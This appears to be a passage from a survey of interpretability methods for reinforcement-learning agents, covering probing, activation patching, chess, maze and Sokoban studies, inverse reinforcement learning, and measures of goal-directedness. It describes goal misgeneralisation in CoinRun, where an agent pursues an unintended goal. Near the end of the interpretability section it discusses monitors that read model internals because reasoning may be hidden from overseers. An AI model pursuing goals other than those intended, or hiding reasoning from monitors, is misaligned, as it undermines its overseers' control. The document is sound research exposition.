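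Even then, the probe shows only that the information is present. If an agent always goes right, its middle units still receive the input for the key, so a probe may well read "has the key" from them with perfect accuracy, even though the key makes no difference to what the agent does.

### Testing a concept with an intervention

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. Copying activity from one run into another is called *activation patching*:

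1. Run the network in cell 5 with the key, and save the activity of a few middle units.
2. Run it in cell 5 without the key, but replace the activity of those units with the saved values.
3. Let the network finish its calculation, and check whether its choice changes from left to right.
4. Repeat the test with other units for comparison.

It matters which units researchers replace. Replacing all sixteen units would certainly change the choice made by any network that follows the best policy, because its outputs depend only on those units. The test is informative only when a small, specific replacement has the predicted effect.

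Two variants are common. In *ablation*, researchers remove some activity instead of replacing it. In *steering*, they push the activity in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + s(h₁ − h₀)

where h₁ and h₀ are the activities with and without the key, and s sets the strength of the push.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, use such tests to define when activity *represents* a property. The activity has to carry information about the property. Removing that information has to make the network worse at its task. It must also be possible to plant the information where it doesn't belong, so that the network wrongly treats one case as another. The agent that always goes right meets only the first condition.

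Interventions have weaknesses too. If two units both carry the information about the key, switching off just one may change nothing, even though the network uses both. An artificial change can also put the network into an internal state that never arises in normal use, so its response may not reflect how it normally works.

A successful intervention also doesn't prove that the researcher has chosen the right label. In the network that follows the lamp, a probe for "has the key" would pick up the activity that tracks the lamp, because the two always coincide in ordinary runs. That activity would pass all three tests for representing the key, and only a run with a broken bulb would reveal the mistake. Mechanistic claims therefore also depend on the range of inputs tested.

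### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known early studies of this kind examined what AlphaZero's network had learned about chess. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activity in different layers and at different stages of training. Many of the concepts were quantities that the conventional chess engine Stockfish calculates, such as the balance of material.

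After training, the probes could predict many of these concepts accurately, although nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for resembling a human player. The researchers also studied which openings it chose during training, and found that its knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the time many of the concepts became readable.

The target system is a list of human chess terms, with a record of when and where each becomes readable in the network. McGrath and colleagues discuss the difficulties of probing, and their results don't show whether the network uses a given concept to choose a move, or how. The account also leaves out the search program, and probes for human terms can't discover anything that people have no term for.

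Schut and colleagues (2023) worked on that last problem in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that the human games lacked. They then searched the network's activity for new concepts without starting from a human list, using earlier versions of AlphaZero to help select complex positions. They conveyed each concept with *prototypes*, which are positions that illustrate it.

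Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. With only four players, the study shows that experts can learn something from the network, but not how reliably they do so or exactly what they learned.

Unusually, the interpretation here is a set of examples rather than a description. A grandmaster who plays better after studying them may have grasped AlphaZero's concept, or may have formed a different idea that leads to the same moves. Schut and colleagues state that they found only a subset of the possible concepts, and that one plan may involve several. A large part of their aim is to learn from the agent, as it was for Skirzyński and colleagues, who taught people an agent's planning strategy.

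Research since the two chess studies has focused more on interventions and on the steps that lead to a network's choice.

### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, identified some internal activity and used it to control the agent, a mouse that moves through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

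The network processes a picture of the maze in layers. Each layer consists of *channels*, which are grids of numbers that roughly follow the layout of the picture. The researchers found eleven channels whose activity tracks the location of the cheese. When they altered these channels by hand, or copied in activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often headed for the location that the new activity indicated.

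The eleven channels controlled the mouse only partly. When the researchers copied activity from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, in most of the examples the mouse still went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training. Evidently, other influences in the network also affect the route, and the eleven channels do not override them.

The target system is a location on the map, and the interpretation is that these channels mark where the cheese is and that the mouse's route partly depends on them. This leaves out how the network finds a way around the walls and how it chooses between the cheese and the corner, which are most of what it does. The study's lasting contribution was its method, which researchers have since adapted to other agents.

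### Looking ahead in chess

A strong chess move often depends on what will happen several moves later. A search program works this out by trying the moves, but a network might choose well using only patterns in the current position. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether its network considers future moves when it runs without a search program.

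The researchers used tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that would be hard to judge without looking ahead. The network holds separate activity for each square of the board. When they replaced this activity one square at a time, changes to the squares where pieces would move later in the line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also ablated attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares, and found some that appear to pass information between present and future moves. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

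The target system is a sequence of chess moves. The evidence is stronger than that from the AlphaZero probes, because the interventions show that the network uses the information. But Jenner and colleagues did not describe the algorithm, and they studied one line of play at a time, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. It remained unknown how the network combines look-ahead with simpler rules in ordinary positions.

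Two studies from 2025 filled some of these gaps. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move seems to emerge partway through the network's calculation but the network ends up choosing another. It repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to see whether look-ahead failed, and concludes that look-ahead still operates but the network's learned preferences override it.

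This seriously complicates the mechanistic view. "The network looks ahead" correctly describes part of the computation in these puzzles, but someone who relied on it would still predict the wrong move. The requirement that a causal chain have no gaps is meant to prevent this kind of error. A surrogate trained only to match the final moves would not describe the look-ahead, but it might predict the choice better.

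### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can get stuck for good, so a careless move can make a level impossible to solve. The agents in the next two studies are *model-free*, meaning their designers gave them no model of how the game works and no search program. They still behave as though they plan. For example, they solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

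In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning before they looked for it. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their agent, trained on 250 million moves, played on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its network has three layers with memory, which run three times before each move.

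The researchers guessed that the network would store its plans square by square, using two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either value can also be "never". The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers can fill them in only after an episode.

The researchers trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probe read only the network's activity at the square in question and had 160 parameters, too few to memorise much. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Adding the activity at the eight surrounding squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores the information for each square at that square.

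The comparison with the board is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems, though. A probe that reads one square of the board has no information about the other 63, whereas the network's activity at that square can reflect the whole level. If a probe on the network's activity does better, that shows the network has gathered relevant information from other squares, but a predictable agent without any plan might do that too.

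The rest of the study is therefore essential. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths changed as the network computed. In one example, the network first marked a short, impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, much as in a known method called bidirectional search. By altering the network's activity to encode a different plan, the researchers could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans they chose. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

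The target system is a map of arrows that shows what the agent intends to do with each box, in terms any player can check. It does not show which weights produce the arrows. The description of the search method is based on observing how the arrows change.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described more of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. They found that it stores future moves in particular channels, which they call path channels. The network extends the paths with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If a channel marks a push to the right from one square, a kernel can activate the next square to the right, because the box will be there after the push. Paths grow this way from the boxes and the goals until they meet.

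The network can also abandon a path. Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative path develop.

The target system for this network is an algorithm, and the interpretation comes closer to a causal-mechanistic explanation than anything in the chess or maze studies. The Sokoban network's weights encode how each move changes a position, so this knowledge belongs to the agent, whereas the corridor agent may store nothing about where its moves lead. Taufeeque and colleagues still call their work a partial reverse-engineering. Their account covers the planning algorithm, but not everything in the network that affects its moves.

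### Structure that the policy does not show

All these studies describe a mechanism that helps explain the policy. Some researchers claim that a network's internal structure can change while its policy stays the same.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) studies a mouse that looks for cheese on an open grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training passes through three phases. In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. In phase 2, it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can. In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese from anywhere.

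They measured two things throughout. *Regret* is the best possible return minus the agent's return. The *local learning coefficient* measures how complex the network's solution is. To estimate it, researchers make many small random changes to the network's weights, favouring changes that keep regret low, and calculate

λ ≈ nβ(average regret of the altered networks − regret of the original)

where n and β set how strongly the sampling favours low regret. If the weights can vary a good deal without harm, λ is small and the solution counts as simple. If they have to be precise, λ is large. Unlike a count of rules or nodes, this applies to the network itself and needs no readable translation. At each change of phase, regret fell sharply and complexity rose, as the theory had predicted.

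A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), asked which starting positions each part of the network depends on. The method comes from work on small language models, including *Structural Inference* (2025). A *susceptibility* measures how the complexity of one component responds when a certain starting position becomes slightly more common:

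χ = (1/nβ) · d/dh E[O], at h = 0

Here h is the extra weight on the starting position, and O is the excess regret when only that component's weights vary. E is the average over the altered networks. A positive χ means that more episodes from that position would make the component more complex. The researchers divided the network into six components, so each starting position has six values of χ, and they looked for groups of positions with similar values.

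In phase 1 the mouse ignores its input, yet the susceptibilities already separate the positions from which it can reach the cheese from those where it cannot. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a latent "understanding" of the environment. A simpler explanation is that if the mouse never reaches the cheese from some position, small changes to the weights will rarely affect its return there, so the susceptibility will be close to zero whatever the network represents.

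A more telling result concerns a few positions that stood out. In these, the mouse starts on the left wall with the cheese just to the right of the top-left corner, or on the top row with the cheese just below the corner. The mouse slides along the wall into the corner and stops one step from the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these near misses help the network reach phase 3, so they removed them from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner.

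| Positions removed from training | Runs | In phase 3 by step 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror images | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Near misses | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The experiment confirms that these positions matter for later learning. Someone who knew the phase 1 policy and the grid layout might have guessed this, but the susceptibilities identified the positions without anyone needing that insight.

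The main claim concerns phase 3, when the mouse takes a shortest path from every position. At the start of this phase, the susceptibilities fall into two groups, one for positions that the phase 2 policy already handled and one for the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network uses a simple routine for the first group and a more complex one for the second, even though the policy is equally good in both.

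They tested this kind of division by steering. For each position, they recorded the network's activity, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded the activity again. They then measured how hard they had to push the first activity towards the second before the mouse stopped heading for the cheese. They ran the test on agents trained with the cheese anywhere on the grid. About four-fifths of these agents treated one or two directions differently from the others. In measurements near the end of the network, those directions were harder to steer in 76% of 79 runs.

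Changing the training episodes could also influence the division. When a fifth of them started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 60 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% of runs without the change.

During phase 3, the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold while the policy hardly changed, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as the network simplifying its solution. But the steering results do not fully fit this interpretation. By the end of training, particular directions stood out in the susceptibilities in only 2 of 97 runs, yet the directions that had stood out earlier were still harder to steer. In another set of runs, some agents skipped phase 2. If the simple routine were left over from phase 2, steering should have differed less between directions in these agents, but it differed more.

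There is good evidence that networks with almost the same policy can differ inside, and that the difference affects how they respond to interventions. The evidence for two separate routines is much weaker, and Elliott and colleagues list the question as unresolved. The target system is a set of numbers for each position and component. It shows which positions the network treats alike but not the steps it uses to process them, so most of the computation remains undescribed.

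### Coverage, concepts and cost

A common objection to mechanistic work is that it explains too little. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top AI models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The agents in this section are far smaller than those models, but the accounts of how they work are also partial.

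One reply is that how much an interpretation must cover depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying from the field that networks can be interpreted only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough to steer or monitor an agent, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs a much finer one. This reply is a good defence of the maze study, whose aim was to control the mouse, but it doesn't help an inspector who has to rule out a behaviour, because the cause of that behaviour may lie in the part of the network that nobody has described.

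Another objection is that researchers find only the concepts they look for. Someone who probed the faulty corridor agent for "has the key" would find it, and might never think to probe for "is past cell 5". Bush and colleagues had to guess their two concepts, and could have missed a plan stored in some other form. Searching for concepts automatically, as Schut and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that automatic methods make their own assumptions. *Sparse autoencoders*, for example, break activity down into a large set of concepts on the assumption that only a few are active at a time and that they add together in a simple way.

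Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of this machinery is unnecessary because the network's own units are already readable. His evidence comes from image and language models. One unit in an image model responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, which researchers had taken as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata contends that the unit responds to a V shape that both share. In newer versions of the same kind of model, he finds that 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Even if Cammarata is right about each unit, a reader still has to work out how the units combine, as with the million-test tree, which people can follow only one path at a time.

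A different response is to translate internal activity directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description alone. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance, and they can test a description by how accurately the activity is reconstructed from it. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so it could in principle produce wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a person.

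The most practical objection is that calculating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation. Elliott and colleagues needed many altered networks for each stage of training they examined, and had to work out how well each one performed. This was feasible on a small grid, where they could calculate regret exactly. In a larger task they would have to estimate it by running the agent repeatedly. Faster estimates may help, and researchers have already applied susceptibilities to a language model with more than a billion weights, where each measurement takes much less computation. Cammarata also proposes using AI agents to run experiments on networks at a scale that human researchers could not manage.

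### The turn away from full explanation

Two leading research teams have recently given up full explanation as their main goal. Both work largely on language models, so their decisions bear only indirectly on the agents in this section. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

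Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. This proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 18 months. It investigates why models have misbehaved and builds monitors that read their internal activity.

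Lindsey gives more urgent reasons to look inside the network. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's outputs may miss more of what leads to its actions. Anthropic already uses monitors that rely partly on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

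These teams have therefore changed how much of the network they try to explain. This approach is better suited to monitoring an agent than to guaranteeing its behaviour, because a monitor can be useful if it catches one kind of misbehaviour often enough. To guarantee that an agent never does something, researchers would need a complete account of its network. Taufeeque and colleagues produced one of the most detailed accounts of an agent so far, but it explains only part of a network that plays a single puzzle game.

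## Is saying what an agent wants and believes an interpretation?

Many descriptions of agents don't mention the network. For example, "It wants the door open and believes the key is on the left" explains why the corridor agent steps left in cell 5, using a target system of goals and beliefs. This explanation is about as short as the two-line rule. Unlike the eighteen-row table, it also predicts what the agent will do in corridors it has never entered. If the agent could see that the key was on the right, its belief should change and it should go right.

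An agent's goals and beliefs predict its behaviour only when taken together, so it is hard to infer either from behaviour alone. An agent that steps left might want the key and believe it is on the left, or might want to avoid the key and believe it is on the right. Researchers usually either assume the agent's beliefs are correct and infer its goal, or assume its goal and infer its beliefs.

### The intentional stance

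The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires. When we take the *intentional stance* towards something, we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, which does whatever its beliefs suggest will satisfy its desires. When we take the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, summarise Dennett's view as saying that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. We therefore don't have to find the goal inside the system first.

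Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are equally simple. A game-playing computer is a strong case for the intentional stance, which explains behavior by beliefs and desires. For example, the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without search. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

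The corridor agent resembles the thermostat, since its rule is as short as its goal. In the Go example, "it wants to win" lets anyone predict that the program will beat a weak opponent, but a reader who plays badly can't use it to work out the program's next move. Knowing an agent's goal is often more useful for predicting results than for predicting actions, because to predict an action the reader must plan about as well as the agent.

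### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy that earns it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy. A reward function fits policy π if no other action is ever better than the one π chooses:

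Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Here Q is calculated with the proposed reward, for an agent that follows π after the first action.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because both sides are zero. "It wants nothing" therefore fits every policy, including the best corridor policy and those of the faulty agent and the agent that flips a coin. To exclude such solutions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls silly, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also describe adding a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours explanations in which only a few states are worth reaching.

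Many sensible rewards remain even after these exclusions. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to change a reward function substantially without changing which policies are best. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number for each state, and add a difference in potential to each reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

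Over an episode, the additions cancel because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the additions don't change which policy is best.

In the corridor, let Φ be 1 when the agent has the key and the door is closed, and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, the new reward is 0.9 for picking up the key, −0.1 for each later move that leaves the door closed, and 0 for opening the door. Put into words, the original agent wants to open the door, while the new one likes finding the key, dislikes carrying it, and cares about the door only as a way to stop. Yet the best policy is the same, and its return from cell 5 is still 0.25.

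Moving the key or the door would not tell these two accounts apart, because potential shaping preserves the best policies in every layout. No other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to do this. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the researcher already knows something about how the environment works.

More behavioural data does not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They found that multiple rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

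Potential shaping is mostly harmless if you only want to predict the agent, since the original and shaped rewards both give the right prediction. It is a problem if you think behaviour must reveal a single true goal. Predictions can be wrong when two goals agree in every situation observed so far but disagree in the next one.

### Moving the key

Suppose a new corridor agent can see where the key is and remember where it has been, and that the key was always in cell 0 during training. We could describe the agent as following "fetch the key, then open the door", "go to the left end, then to the right end", or the old rule, "left without the key, right with it". The table gives the number of moves each description predicts from cell 5 until the door opens.

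| Position of the key | Fetch the key, then open the door | Left end, then right end | Left without the key, right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Cell 3 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Cell 7 | 4 | 14 | Never |

With the key in cell 0, all three descriptions predict the same fourteen moves, so running more episodes with the key there would not distinguish them. With the key in cell 3, an agent heading for the left end walks past the point where an agent fetching the key would turn round. It still picks up the key on the way and opens the door, so a researcher who recorded only successes would miss the difference.

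Another test, with the key in cell 7, distinguishes the key-fetcher from the old rule. The rule sends the agent to the left wall, where it keeps pushing forever. The earlier 82-number network has no input for the key's position, so it couldn't deliberately fetch a key from cell 7. The two-line rule therefore describes that network better than "It wants the key" does, even though both descriptions are perfect in the original corridor.

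### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

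The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward function was correct, so anyone who inferred what the agent wanted from it would have been wrong.

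As in the corridor, counting successes can mislead, here by making an agent look moderately interested in coins. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the standard agent may owe its small advantage to being better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and kept going when it passed one.

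The original results fitted the goal "move right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued to the right.

Evidence from another part of the network suggests a different goal. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the expected return and whose estimates guide the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. So training rewarded the coin, but the critic's estimate was highest near the wall, and the actor went right. "It wants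 to go right" best predicts what the agent does, because only the actor chooses its moves, but it describes the whole network poorly.

The agent learned the wrong goal because the coin's position varied too little in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

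Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a game with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed the keys it already had. Someone who saw only the training levels could easily have said that the agent wanted to open chests.

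### Comparing goals with reactions

In the corridor and CoinRun, researchers chose between goals after thinking of a test. Orseau and colleagues tried to make the choice between a goal and a mere reaction a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the description maps its inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* if the description names something it optimises. Both descriptions give a probability for the observed behaviour, and Bayes' rule compares them:

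P(agent | behaviour) = Mₐ / (Mₐ + M_d)

Mₐ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and M_d is the average over the device descriptions. The formula assumes that the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent moved toward one of the balloons and made mistakes at some unknown rate. Averaging over so many rules lowers the probability for devices, since most of the rules predict any given path badly. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better.

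| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.85 for the direct path means the agent description is more than 900 times as probable as the device description. Even the detour, which took 66 steps instead of 36, favours the agent description, because it would be hard to reach that balloon by simple reactions.

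The result for following walls is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues point out that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is enough to describe the agent, even if "it wants to avoid walls" seems tempting. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they compared. The score shows only that the rule predicts the path better than assuming the agent wants to reach a balloon.

The calculation also leaves out the planning that an agent description requires. "Reach the magenta balloon" predicts a path only after someone has worked out the shortest route, and the score does not count that work. If devices could be any computer program, one of them could contain a route planner and the name of the balloon. It would make the same predictions as the agent description, so the goal's advantage could never exceed the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs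 for their running time as well as their length, though this can penalize devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent. They then have to penalize goals more to compensate.

Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralisation on this comparison. An agent has the wrong goal if it earns little reward but the agent description still fits its behaviour better than the device description. They tested this on paths they generated by hand in a grid of 400 cells, where a lower score means a better fit. A policy that went to the old location of its target scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. The comparison separates pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, but they acknowledge that it soon becomes impractical in large environments.

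### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues ask how far a particular goal helps to predict a policy, instead of asking whether the system is an agent. They start with a *utility function*, which scores outcomes much as a reward does, and imagine optimisers of every level of competence. At each level they use the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid building in other assumptions. In standard reinforcement learning problems, these policies have the form

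π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q_β(s, a))

where Q_β is the utility to expect after action a if the optimiser continues at the same level. When β is 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is the best improvement over random guessing that any β can achieve:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k))]

Here k is the number of available actions, the sum is over the decisions in an episode, and the average is over the episodes that π produces.

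A mouse with a single choice, to go towards the cheese or away from it, scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, if it always goes towards the cheese or always goes away from it, because the measure counts consistent avoidance as much as consistent pursuit. A utility of zero everywhere predicts random behaviour and always scores 0, so the measure excludes this trivial solution to inverse reinforcement learning.

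MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant doesn't change the score, and that a system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. But if a system influences a later result only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result, so the measure can't distinguish ends from means in such cases.

Another limitation is that the measure depends only on how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations used to calculate it, so goals that predict different behaviour only in other situations get the same score. In the corridor, with a time limit of fourteen moves, the best policy scores 14 × 0.69, or about 9.7, for the goal of opening the door, and the same for the goal of visiting the left end and then the right.

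In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a grid task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The best policy's score, measured against the true reward, fell because reaching the target had become weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the true one described it better.

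The search for a goal has to be restricted because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, just as every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose which variables the goal can depend on, such as positions but not actions. If the researcher leaves out the variable that matters, the score may be misleadingly low.

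Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the observer has to choose which goal to attribute to the agent. A mouse could be described as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They think several readings can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference.

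Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the framework, but length and fidelity also depend on a stated vocabulary and set of states. Two researchers who agree on the variables and the test situations will get the same score, and they can settle some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions by changing the situation. For example, they could replace the cheese with a different piece, or feed the mouse first.

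*Discovering Agents* makes this kind of change part of its definition of an agent, which is a system that would adapt if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the ideal size to reduce the flow through a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate a system's true goals from ones that only happen to fit its behavior.

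### When does a policy contain beliefs?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal, assuming we know how the environment works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead give an agent known goals and use its choices to recover a *world model*, an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees everything relevant, the rules never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent takes a goal as an input, and a goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

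|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a step right on a slippery floor succeeds with an unknown probability. A researcher asks the agent to try the step 100 times and to signal with its first move whether it is aiming for at most 60 successes or for more than 60. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If the researcher repeats the question with other numbers and the agent's choice switches at around 70, its policy contains the information that the step succeeds about 70% of the time.

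Suppose an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. Its policy then determines the probability of a 50% event to within about 0.075. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error can be as large as about 0.015, more than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know little about rare accidents. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even its optimal policy contains no information about these probabilities.

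They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment.

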